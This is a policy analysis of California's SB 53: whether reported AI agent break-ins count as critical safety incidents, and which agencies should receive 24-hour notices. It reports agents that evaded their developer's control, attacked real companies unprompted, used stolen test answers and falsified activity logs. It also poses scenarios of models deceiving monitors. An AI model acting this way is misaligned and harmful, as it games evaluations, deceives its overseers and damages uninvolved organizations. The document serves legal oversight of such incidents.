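OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 logs of its own tests. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told the hearing that the company had found three cases in which its models entered the systems of real organizations. An outside partner that ran the tests had left an internet connection open, so the models had not broken out of a sandbox. They had been told in their instructions that they had no connection. Some of the organizations had names similar to those of the fictional test targets.

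Guru added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she used the term in SB 53's sense, that case could not have been a critical safety incident, whatever harm it caused, because every part of the definition of such an incident refers to a frontier model.

Meta disclosed a broadly similar incident, and Google later confirmed one, which The Indian Express covered in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Mission Local reports that in early September, Reuters also linked OpenAI to agents that had taken over a German website in May. None of these accounts mentions an injury.

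### Did the break-in meet the conditions?

Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face break-in against the definition of a critical safety incident in July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure. The parts of the definition that require harm were easy to rule out, because nobody was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The incident fell short of these parts because of its outcome more than the agents' conduct. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without human direction and had evaded their developer's control, both of which are on SB 53's list of what a model must be doing for a risk to count as catastrophic.

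If any amount of harm from such an event were enough, the case for calling the break-in a critical safety incident would be much stronger, because Hugging Face certainly suffered some harm. Anyone making that case would still have to show that the event carried a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena examined the remaining danger, deception, element by element. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because the agents had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Alternatively, the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, the public had no information on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

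Later evidence strengthened the case for deception. METR's report, published in late August, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Falsifying records is more obviously deceptive than escaping a sandbox. But deception counts under SB 53 only if the model deceives the developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and an agent might falsify a log mainly to get a better score.

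Commentators disagree about whether the testing exception applies. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the exception probably did not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled setting, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their view fits the text better. The exception covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" means using deceptive techniques against the developer. If the exception covered every evaluation, a developer would never have to report a model that deceived it during testing, however dangerous the deception.

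Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy. They accepted that autonomous hacking can make a model's actions more consequential, but said the same of most improvements in AI. The break-in caused little financial harm and no injuries, so they considered it too remote from the mass casualties or enormous losses that the statute describes.

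This part of their argument is open to challenge because the deception kind of incident requires a demonstration of increased risk, not harm, so a lack of damage doesn't rule one out. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. A regulator could reasonably conclude that several hundred agents cooperating to break into another company, and falsifying records as they went, demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. But SB 53 gives no measure of what is material, so a regulator could also reasonably conclude that they didn't.

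The break-in does not appear to have put anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, so it does not appear to have required the 24-hour notice. The agents broke into a platform that stores models and data to get test answers. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan mentioned a California city that had just had to shut down its technology, including its 911 systems, because of a cyberattack, though she did not say that AI was involved. If OpenAI's agents had disabled an emergency line, people might have been in imminent danger within minutes. But unless the incident also involved deception that met the definition, OpenAI would have had no duty to give notice until someone was hurt.

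The Hugging Face break-in began on 11 July, and OpenAI discovered its agents' connection to it on 20 July. Counting from that discovery, the urgent notice would have been due on 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public, if all the conditions had been met. A 15-day report would have been due by 4 August. The agents' earlier conduct inside OpenAI's network might count as a separate incident with an earlier discovery date. If the alert of 27 June counted as its discovery, a 15-day report would have been due by 12 July, while the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems.

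OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Outsiders still find it hard to judge what its staff understood at each stage. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, covered only 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how effectively it investigated the incident.

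### The state's position

The Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity held the August hearing jointly. The agenda, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California State Assembly, 2026), lists Cal OES as a witness on the state's preparedness. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director in charge of the agency's Homeland Security Division, described the break-ins as the first publicly confirmed cases in which frontier models, acting on their own, compromised the live systems of uninvolved companies. He said the state had learned of them through voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation.

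Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. Without answering yes or no, Snow said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He didn't explain which part of the definition was not met. His answer is consistent with there being no injuries and less than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't show how Cal OES assessed possible deception. METR had not yet published its evidence on that question.

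A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company. That is true of the statute, but critics had complained that it missed an especially serious incident, and few had argued for reporting every one. Snow told the hearing that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change. He said the state's cybersecurity center had also briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties since the break-ins.

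There is no public record of a critical safety incident report under SB 53, either before the hearing or since. This is weak evidence that none has been filed, because the reports are exempt from disclosure and Cal OES does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027.

### The critics' reply

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced. She also said that when the law passed, no company met its thresholds, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. But Singer and Phillips-Robins had reported in October 2025 that outside analysts already put a few models above the computing threshold.

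She also described loss of control as requiring a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The statute requires only one death or bodily injury, but it must have already happened. Her main objection still holds, because a loss of control that injures nobody is not reportable under that heading.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the break-in because it had several ways to trigger a report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, said that SB 1047 would have allowed the state to start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. These claims are hard to test because SB 1047 never took effect. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not regard the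 work as finished.

Arnold and Llerena object that, under this definition, a developer may have to establish whether a model deceived it and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether an incident is reportable. A report should help the government answer those same questions. The 24-hour deadline makes the problem worse because the developer has to answer them during the emergency.

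But they think only a small number of the most severe incidents need a rapid response from law enforcement, and that events like the Hugging Face break-in could have a later deadline. Someone could therefore believe that OpenAI should have had to report the break-in, but not within a day. OpenAI has itself called for SB 53 to be amended to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), and Ziosi also urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

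Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the break-in. Mission Local's report does not specify which laws he is examining. An investigation could cover what METR and Redwood agreed to leave out, including what Calvin called the "open question of what OpenAI knew and when".

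## Why does the law name no single agency for urgent notices?

The 24-hour notice began as a committee amendment in July 2025, and its first wording did not name a specific recipient. Committee staff explained why someone other than the Attorney General should hear about an emergency first. But neither the bill analyses nor the September hearing on the final text includes a reason for letting the developer choose the recipient.

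The reporting rules changed several times along the way:

| Version | Ordinary report | Urgent notice |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Attorney General, within 72 hours | None |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Attorney General, within 15 days | None |
| SB 53, with the committee amendments of 16 July 2025 | Attorney General, within 15 days | An appropriate authority, as soon as practicable and within 24 hours |
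| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | Cal OES, within 15 days | An appropriate authority, within 24 hours |

### SB 1047's single deadline

SB 1047 would have required a developer to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) sets no shorter deadline for emergencies and names no other recipient.

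An event counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of four ways:

- the model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- the model's weights escaped, or someone stole them, misused them, gained unauthorized access to them or released them by accident;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- someone used the model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

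Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The incident only had to raise the risk of such a harm, so a developer might have had to report the theft of its model's weights before anyone used them.

This definition gives some support to Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being asked to, and the controls meant to contain them failed. But the state would have had to show that the break-in "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, and people could have disagreed about that, as they now do about SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk".

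SB 1047 also defined the start of the reporting period more clearly. The 72 hours ran from when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. SB 53 uses only the word "discovers", which leaves a developer more room to argue that it was still investigating.

The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. But incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General, whose office would have enforced the law.

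### How the 24-hour notice entered SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The group recommended that developers report "adverse events" and that users be able to report them voluntarily. In the passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its July analysis, the group argued that combining these reports would help governments and companies learn from complications, malfunctions and near misses. That kind of learning doesn't require same-day notice of each incident.

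Senator Scott Wiener added a reporting duty to SB 53 on 8 July. According to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, developers would have had 15 days to tell the Attorney General about incidents such as major cyberattacks or loss of control of a model. That was five times as long as SB 1047 had allowed, and the release included no shorter deadline for emergencies.

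The committee took up the bill on 16 July. Its staff compared the 15-day deadline with the 72 hours allowed under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which had passed both houses of that state's legislature. They asked whether an effective response required faster reporting, and whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat.

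Staff proposed a "tiered system" in which developers would alert law enforcement first and report to the Attorney General later. They wrote that police could respond quickly in ways that the Attorney General might not be able to. Wiener accepted the amendment, and the committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that technology companies had renewed their objections to the bill, but its account of the committee's additions mentions audits and not the urgent notice.

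In their explanation, staff wrote that developers would notify "the appropriate law enforcement authority", but the amendment they had drafted required notice to "an authority" and mentioned law enforcement and public safety agencies only as possibilities. Both documents appeared together, so the broader wording was not a later compromise. Staff may have used "law enforcement" as shorthand, or they may have wanted to cover health departments and fire services without explaining why.

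### Why the bioweapon example no longer fits

The committee's example of a model that helped develop a bioweapon fits poorly with the enacted definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires harm. The example fit the broader July definition much better.

The July amendments counted it as a critical safety incident when a model first reached a danger threshold set by its developer. The bill listed expert-level help in creating a biological weapon among the dangerous capabilities. A developer that found its model had given such help might well have concluded that the model had crossed a threshold. If lives were in imminent danger, the 24-hour duty would then have applied before any attack. The amendments also counted the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if it had injured nobody.

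By 5 September, amendments had removed the threshold item and limited the item on weights to cases of death or bodily injury. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the narrower definitions among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, but staff kept the bioweapon example. The example is therefore better evidence of what the committee wanted in July than of what the final text requires.

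### The September changes

Developers would have sent ordinary reports to the Attorney General under the bill's 2 September text, but to Cal OES under the 5 September text, according to floor analyses of the two versions. Neither analysis gives a reason for the change.

Cost may have been one reason. The state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, estimated that it would need eight staff positions and outside consultants under the bill, costing about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. It said it could not do the work without new funding. But the estimate also covered investigations and enforcement, and the Attorney General kept the power to enforce the law.

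The Governor's administration may also have asked for the change. Wiener told the committee on 11 September that he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration" on the recent amendments, according to CalMatters' transcript. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final round came out of negotiations with the administration and others. Cal OES is part of the Governor's office, while the Attorney General is elected separately. But neither man said who had proposed Cal OES, and nobody at the hearing mentioned the 24-hour notice.

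The change of recipient weakened the committee's argument. In July, staff had said that police could respond in ways the Attorney General might not be able to. In September, they repeated the sentence almost word for word, with Cal OES in place of the Attorney General. A legal office might be slow to act in an emergency, but the argument is less convincing when applied to the agency that coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. There may be good reasons to call the police before Cal OES, but staff did not give any.

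The wording of the urgent notice requirement also changed between 16 July and 5 September. The July version required disclosure "as soon as practicable", and within 24 hours at most. A developer that could have called the police within an hour would have had to do so. The enacted version keeps only the 24-hour limit, so a developer that waits 23 hours still complies. In September, staff still wrote that developers had to notify the police "immediately", although the bill no longer required this.

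The July text also required developers to disclose incidents "in accordance with applicable law", where the enacted text has "as required by law". The earlier phrase plainly means that developers must follow other laws when they give notice. This supports the broader reading of the final phrase, that SB 53 itself requires the notice. A developer could argue that lawmakers changed the words to change the meaning. But limiting the rule to cases where another law already required notice would have been a major concession, and the committee's September list of significant ways the bill had been narrowed doesn't mention this change.

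The September text also extended the duty to every frontier developer. The July text had covered only those with annual revenue above $100 million.

These changes attracted little attention. In September the committee printed letters from both sides, none of which discussed the 24-hour notice. Anthropic, which supported the bill, listed the 15-day report among the bill's main requirements, and the industry groups' complaint about timing concerned only that report. The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly on 12 September and 29 to 8 in the Senate the next day.

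### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act influenced SB 53 mainly as a point of comparison. The version that California's lawmakers saw set a 72-hour deadline, and the committee mentioned no separate deadline for emergencies. California gives developers more time than that bill did for most incidents, but less for the most urgent ones. A developer whose model had deceived it without endangering anyone would have had three days to report under the New York bill but has 15 in California. If the deception put lives in imminent danger, California would require notice within 24 hours, two days sooner than the New York bill.

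New York's law has since changed, so this comparison applies only to the 2025 bill. Illinois adopted its law, SB 315, after California passed SB 53, so the Illinois law could not have influenced the wording of California's clause.

### The case for leaving the choice open

The committee's argument about speed is the only one that lawmakers or their staff made directly. If someone is about to release a pathogen, police officers can go to the building, while a state office that collects reports cannot. But speed alone doesn't explain why the developer may choose whom to notify, since the law could have named the police department where the danger is.

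The statute's wording suggests a broader reason, which is that different dangers call for different agencies. It requires an authority that is appropriate "based on the nature of that incident". A police department might be the right choice for a planned shooting but a poor one for contaminated water or a disease outbreak. No single agency handles all of these well, and a list written in 2025 might have left out an agency needed in a future emergency.

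Naming no single agency also helps when the danger is outside California, although nobody made this point in the analyses or at the September hearing. Wiener told the committee that the law applies to companies doing business in California, wherever they have their headquarters. The people in danger could also be anywhere. If an AI agent were tampering with equipment at a hospital in Ohio, SB 53 would let the developer call the Ohio police directly, whereas a California agency would have no authority there and could only pass the warning on.

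Another likely advantage of direct notice is that the warning doesn't pass through other offices, each of which can delay it or lose details. An engineer who speaks to the responders can also answer their questions. This assumes that the developer knows whom to call.

### The case for one named recipient

Lawmakers and their staff did not argue for sending every urgent notice to one agency, even though SB 1047 had sent all its reports to a single recipient. The main arguments have to come from the law's text and from how emergencies usually work.

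The most obvious advantage of a single agency is that a developer would not have to search for a contact during a crisis. The developer may know that a model is causing harm without knowing which city the victims are in, or whether the danger is a matter for the police, a health department or a utility regulator. It could call the agency first and let officials work out who should respond. A named agency could also train a team to question engineers and judge whether a warning was credible, whereas a police department might receive one such notice in a decade.

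Lawyers have already misread the clause that leaves the agency open. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says that both the 15-day report and the 24-hour notice go to OES, and Goodwin, McGuireWoods and Brookings made the same mistake. A developer in a crisis would have less time to check the text than these organizations had.

A single recipient would also make the law easier to enforce. The Attorney General could check one agency's records to see whether a notice had arrived on time. Under the current wording, the Attorney General may have to argue about whether the developer chose an "appropriate" agency, and a developer acting in good faith may worry about a penalty for choosing the wrong one.

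The argument for a complete record has more support in the legislative papers. The working group wanted governments to combine incident reports and learn from them, which one office could do if it received every urgent notice. But the committee worried in July that if only the Attorney General saw incident reports, other officials who could respond might overlook serious risks. Sending every notice to one office therefore helps only if that office shares the information. Developers probably must file the 15-day report as well as the urgent notice, in which case Cal OES already gets a record of most emergencies.

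Whether the law should name one agency or leave the choice of recipient open depends mostly on which would cause the longer delay. A named agency has to answer at any hour and pass the warning on quickly, or it will slow the response. Leaving the choice open works well only if developers have identified their contacts in advance. A company that starts looking for the right contact after its model has hurt someone could lose hours that a state duty officer would have saved.

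An earlier version of SB 53 would have partly solved that problem without naming an agency. The July text required each large developer to publish a safety protocol describing how it would respond to a critical safety incident, including "who the large developer will notify" and when. Officials could have read those protocols in advance and told a company that it had chosen the wrong agency. By 5 September, the bill required only a description of how the developer approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A company can still include its emergency contacts, but the law does not expressly require it to.

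## Which agencies would receive an urgent notice in practice?

No published rule or procedure assigns urgent notices to particular agencies, and there is no public record of a developer sending one under SB 53. The likely recipients can only be inferred from the wording of the act and the agencies' general powers, which are well established. For a danger at a known place in California, the most likely recipients are the local police or fire department, or the county health officer if the danger is a disease. The FBI is a more likely recipient for an attack that crosses city or state lines. If the developer can't tell where the danger is, the state's 24-hour warning center may be the best available recipient.

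### What jurisdiction means for each agency

An agency's jurisdiction depends on where it can act and what subjects it handles, and an urgent notice has to go to an agency with jurisdiction in both respects. SB 53 doesn't say whose location determines the territory. The duty exists because people are in danger, so their location should normally matter more than that of the developer's offices. If a San Francisco company's model is endangering hospital patients in Fresno, the San Francisco police can do little to help. They would have a stronger claim to jurisdiction if someone had stolen the model's weights from an office in the city.

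City police have general authority within city limits. County sheriffs cover unincorporated areas and cities that pay them for policing. Either can sometimes act elsewhere in California, for instance with the consent of the local chief or sheriff, but a developer has no reason to rely on that when it could call the right department.

Local agencies don't need evidence of a crime before they respond to an emergency. A provision of the state's 911 law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* (2025), affirms public agencies' "duty, responsibility, and jurisdiction" to respond quickly to people who call 911 for fire, medical, rescue or other emergency services. These agencies therefore have authority to send help to people endangered by a model acting on its own, even if there is no human suspect.

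The California Highway Patrol works statewide, mainly policing highways and protecting state property and employees. It would be a sensible agency to notify if a model were interfering with vehicles or a state building's systems, but a less obvious one for an incident at a private hospital or in a city's water supply.

The FBI investigates federal crimes throughout the country, including computer intrusions, terrorism and biological weapons offenses. It can open an investigation before it knows which city the victims are in. But many emergencies involve no federal crime, and the FBI has no general responsibility for accidents.

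Health and environmental agencies cover narrower subjects. The health officers of counties and a few cities are responsible for controlling communicable disease in their areas, with support from the California Department of Public Health. The main local body for chemical releases is the unified program agency, which enforces hazardous materials rules and is usually part of a county environmental health department or a fire department. The State Water Resources Control Board regulates drinking water.

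Several of these agencies could have jurisdiction over the same incident. SB 53 requires disclosure to "an authority", in the singular, so a developer that tells one appropriate agency seems to have complied even if it knows another needs the warning too. For example, a developer that warned the FBI about a poisoned water supply might not have to warn the county.

### Whether Cal OES could be the right authority

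SB 53 doesn't define "public safety agency", but the 911 law does. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 53102*, the term means a "functional division of a public agency" that provides firefighting, police, medical or other emergency services. A neighboring section, available on FindLaw, defines a public agency as the state, or a city, county, district or other local body at least partly within California, that provides or has authority to provide such services.

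Both definitions apply only to the part of the Government Code on local emergency telephone systems. They don't control the meaning of SB 53, though a court might use them as a guide. Fire departments and public ambulance services would clearly qualify under these definitions. A county health department plausibly would too, since its work in an outbreak could count as a medical or other emergency service.

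Federal agencies are not on the list. This doesn't affect the FBI, because SB 53 mentions law enforcement agencies separately. But the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect computer networks and essential services, has no police role, so it would have to qualify under SB 53's broader term, "authority". A regulator such as the water board would too, unless a court interpreted "other emergency services" broadly enough to include it.

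A court could rule either way on whether Cal OES is a public safety agency. The answer depends on whether it provides emergency services or only coordinates them, and it is best known for coordination. *Section 53126.5* of the Government Code mentions its Public Safety Communications Division by name, but supporting other agencies' communications is different from sending help to a scene.

Cal OES could receive a valid notice simply as an authority that suits the incident, because the enacted text lists law enforcement and public safety agencies only as examples. But lawmakers named Cal OES in the paragraph on 15-day reports and used different words in the next one, on urgent notices. They could have named it again if they had thought it right for every emergency. A more convincing reading is that Cal OES is appropriate for some incidents, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure in several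 counties or a danger whose location nobody yet knows, but probably not for a fire at a single known address.

Cal OES already takes urgent calls from companies about hazardous materials. Public.Law's *CA Health & Safety Code Section 25510* requires a business that handles these materials to immediately report an actual or threatened release to Cal OES and the local unified program agency. The text on Counsel Stack lists the agencies that Cal OES must then inform at once, and makes Cal OES the only state body with that duty.

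*Spill & Release Reporting* (2025), a set of training slides from the consultant ESCI EnviroServices, gives companies a short list of whom to call after a spill or release: the local agency, the Cal OES Warning Center and, if necessary, 911. SB 53 gives neither developers nor Cal OES an equivalent list for AI incidents.

If an AI agent tampered with a treatment plant and caused a chlorine leak, both laws could apply. The utility, as the handler of the chemical, would normally have to report the leak. The developer would have a separate duty under SB 53 if the incident met that law's conditions. If "as required by law" means that another statute can identify the right authority, the unified program agency and Cal OES would both be safe choices for the developer too.

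### Who answers, and at what hour

The 24-hour limit includes nights, weekends and holidays, so an agency's opening hours matter almost as much as its powers. Among the state's own contact points, the California State Warning Center, part of Cal OES, has the clearest commitment to answering at any hour. Its staff are on duty 24 hours a day, seven days a week, to look for emerging threats and send alerts to all levels of government, according to a background paper on wildfire oversight (California State Senate, 2023).

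| Contact | Who answers at night | Route for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 911 | Local dispatchers | None known |
| State Warning Center | Duty staff | None known |
| Cal-CSIC | Unclear | The SB 53 portal, for written filings |
| State Threat Assessment Center and regional fusion centers | Varies by center, often an on-call officer | None known |
| FBI field office | An operator or duty agent | None known |
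| FBI national tip line | Call-takers | None known |
| CISA | Operations staff | None known |
| County health department | Usually an on-call officer | None known |

State documents support the entries for the State Warning Center and the portal. The other entries describe usual practice, and individual offices may differ.

Calling 911 is fastest when the danger is near the caller, because the call normally goes to nearby dispatchers. But a developer's engineers may be hundreds of miles from the danger. If an engineer in San Francisco dialed 911 about a hospital in Fresno, a San Francisco dispatcher would have to transfer the call or find the right number. Calling the Fresno dispatch center on its ten-digit number would be quicker, if the developer had looked it up beforehand.

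A 911 call may also fail to reach the right specialist. Under Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 53110* (2023), every 911 system must cover police, firefighting, and emergency medical and ambulance services. Local agencies may add others, such as poison control. The section doesn't list health officers or water regulators, so a dispatcher would have to contact them separately.

Cal-CSIC has more relevant expertise than a dispatcher, at least for cyberattacks. However, the Cal OES page for SB 53 has a link and a QR code but no telephone number, and it doesn't say whether anyone reads new filings overnight. A developer that reported an emergency only through the portal would not know whether an official had seen it.

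Fusion centers are offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence about threats. California has a statewide one, the State Threat Assessment Center, and five regional ones, including centers in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. They are useful for finding out who else needs to know about a threat. But they mainly serve other agencies and don't dispatch police or ambulances, so a developer would do better to reach a responder before calling a fusion center.

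The FBI has field offices in Los Angeles, Sacramento, San Diego and San Francisco. Its national tip line takes reports on every kind of federal crime, so an AI developer's call would be one of many unrelated tips. A field office is probably the better contact, especially for a company that already knows one of its cybercrime agents.

### The procedures Cal-CSIC is writing

Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director who testified at the August hearing, said Cal-CSIC was establishing standard operating procedures for AI incidents, which may make some of this clearer. The CalMatters transcript is slightly garbled here, but the aims were to have "clear response options" and to involve "the right agencies" when someone reports an extreme case.

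Snow said Cal-CSIC was coordinating directly with bodies including CISA, the FBI, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the national and California networks of fusion centers. It was also working with operators of critical infrastructure, private cybersecurity firms, and the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which circulates warnings about cyber threats among state and local governments. Snow's division contains both Cal-CSIC and the State Threat Assessment Center, so the state's cyber specialists and its main fusion center already answer to the same official.

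His list included no police department, sheriff, fire service or health department. Some may be involved through the fusion centers, and Cal-CSIC's finished procedures may cover them. But the partners he named mostly deal with cyber threats and intelligence, so they are better suited to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which had prompted much of the hearing, than to a disease outbreak.

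Snow gave no completion date, although SB 53 had been in force for seven months. He also didn't say whether the procedures would cover a notice that a developer sends to another agency. When he described the law to the committees, he mentioned the portal and the quarterly risk summaries but not the 24-hour notice. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing also left it out, and described incident reports as going to Cal OES.

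Cal-CSIC is also preparing a cybersecurity "collaboration playbook" under another California law, AB 979. Snow said it would set out ways to share information across the cyber and AI communities, but he did not connect it with urgent notices.

### Four possible incidents

The table applies these powers and contact points to four invented incidents in California. The first contact in every row is an inference. The last column lists the agencies whose ordinary responsibilities best match the danger.

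| Incident | Likely first contact | Agency with legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent outside its developer's control disrupts a water utility, and people are hurt | Emergency dispatch for the area the utility serves | Local police and fire for the emergency; the state water board for drinking water; the FBI if there was a criminal intrusion |
| People fall ill from a pathogen that someone made with a model's help | County health officer, or the FBI if a further release seems likely | Health officer and state health department for the outbreak; the FBI for the weapons offense |
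| Attackers use stolen model weights in a continuing attack that has injured people | FBI field office, plus local dispatch if the next victims are known | The FBI for the theft and intrusions; local police where people are in danger |
| A model inside the company deceives its monitors, with no victim and no scene | Cal OES, through the ordinary 15-day report | None clearly, over the model itself |

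The water utility is the easiest case under SB 53, because a loss of control has already injured people. But the developer may have trouble identifying the utility. Snow told the hearing that California has more than 1,300 water districts, some very small. A developer might see in the activity log that its agent had changed settings on a pump controller, but not know who owned the pump. The State Warning Center would then be a reasonable first call, because its staff can contact any county.

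If the developer knows which utility is involved, it should also call the operators, who can switch to manual control. That call alone might not satisfy SB 53, so the developer would be safer making both calls. Many utilities are public bodies, but a water district's control room is not an "authority" in the same sense as the police, and a private water company isn't one at all.

In the pathogen case, the best recipient depends on what the developer knows. The developer may read about an outbreak and realize that a user had asked its model about the same organism. The health officer then needs to know what the organism might be. If the developer instead has evidence that the user has more of the material and plans to release it, the FBI or local police are the better choice, because the urgent task is to find that person. With few casualties so far, SB 53 might not yet require either call,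 but a developer with this information would have strong reason to call immediately.

Thieves might copy a model's weights from a data center in one state and use them to attack a hospital in another, while living abroad. The data center's local police have jurisdiction over the theft but can't protect the patients. The FBI can investigate both the theft and the attack, which makes it the natural first contact. If the developer knows which hospital is under attack, it should also quickly notify the dispatchers there.

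Anthropic has described how it handled a similar misuse case that didn't involve stolen weights. Kyla Guru told the hearing that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organizations. Anthropic shut down the activity, notified the victims and worked with authorities. Guru didn't say which authorities, or how soon they heard. Her account suggests that a developer may contact victims directly as well as through an agency.

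In the case of the deceptive model, nobody is in imminent danger on the facts in the table, so the developer would have to file at most the 15-day report. A police dispatcher would have no address to send officers to and probably no crime to record. The Attorney General can enforce SB 53 against the developer, but that power covers only the company's compliance. No agency in California has a clear power to take charge of a model that is misbehaving on its developer's own computers.

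If the developer's engineers could not rule out danger, Cal OES would probably be the most suitable recipient. The engineers might know, for example, that the model had falsified its records for a week and had access to customers' industrial equipment, but not what it had done with that access. The developer could call the State Warning Center and ask for Cal-CSIC, then contact the customers' local agencies once it knew more. A published procedure would help most in this situation, because none of the usual responders is an obvious choice.

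### When the people at risk are outside California

SB 53 lets a developer warn responders in another state directly. If the developer knows the city where people are in danger, it can call that city's dispatch center, though again it would need the center's ten-digit number.

The Attorney General could argue that Cal OES was not an appropriate recipient on its own because it has no authority outside California. In practice, a call to the State Warning Center might still work. Other states have similar warning points, and a federal telephone network links them, so duty staff in California can reach their counterparts at any hour. A developer that didn't know whom to call in another state could ask the center.

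It is harder to determine which agencies should be notified when a danger affects several states. Guru told the August hearing that intruders had broken into about 30 water systems in Minnesota in a single night in late July, and that similar intrusions had occurred across seven states. She didn't know of any use of AI in these attacks. But another witness, who leads a program on cyber and infrastructure resilience at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited an industry report that attackers had used frontier models to study control systems and plan how to cause the most damage.

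If a developer found that its own model was conducting such a campaign, and the incident met SB 53's conditions, a call to one Minnesota police department might satisfy the law, but most of the people in danger would get no warning. The FBI would be a much better choice because its field offices cover all seven states. A careful developer would also tell CISA, which works with water systems nationwide, although CISA's status under SB 53 is less certain.

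The wording does not exclude a foreign police force or health ministry when the people in danger are abroad. A developer with staff in the affected country might know whom to call. Otherwise, the FBI is probably the easiest agency to contact first, because it has representatives in many US embassies. A court's view of whether the FBI has "jurisdiction" over a danger in Brazil, for example, might depend on whether there was also a US crime, such as a computer intrusion from the United States.

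### What the companies' frameworks say

Neither OpenAI nor xAI names any agency in the incident provisions of its published framework.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI says it will check whether it has a legal duty to report an incident and whether any other outreach is advisable. If an incident is reportable, the company will report it to "appropriate authorities" within the required deadlines. This covers the 24-hour deadline in principle but adds little to the statute.

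The order of steps in OpenAI's framework suits the 15-day report better than the 24-hour notice. Staff first detect and triage an incident, then investigate and contain it. For an external report, they gather information from "the investigation and remediation phase", but an urgent notice may have to go out before that phase has produced much. OpenAI doesn't say that staff must finish investigating first, and its promise to meet the deadlines implies that they shouldn't wait too long. But the framework has no separate procedure for emergencies.

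OpenAI's framework refers to a more detailed AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, either of which could contain agencies' telephone numbers and the names of people authorized to call them. Some incidents, such as an attack using stolen model weights, could fall under both plans. The staff handling the theft and the staff handling the model's behavior would then need to agree quickly on who makes the call.

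xAI's position has changed. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that if it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, it "may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies". It specifically included agencies that could help prevent or mitigate the incident. The company kept full discretion, since it would do this only if it judged notice to be warranted, but the passage described something close to an urgent notice.

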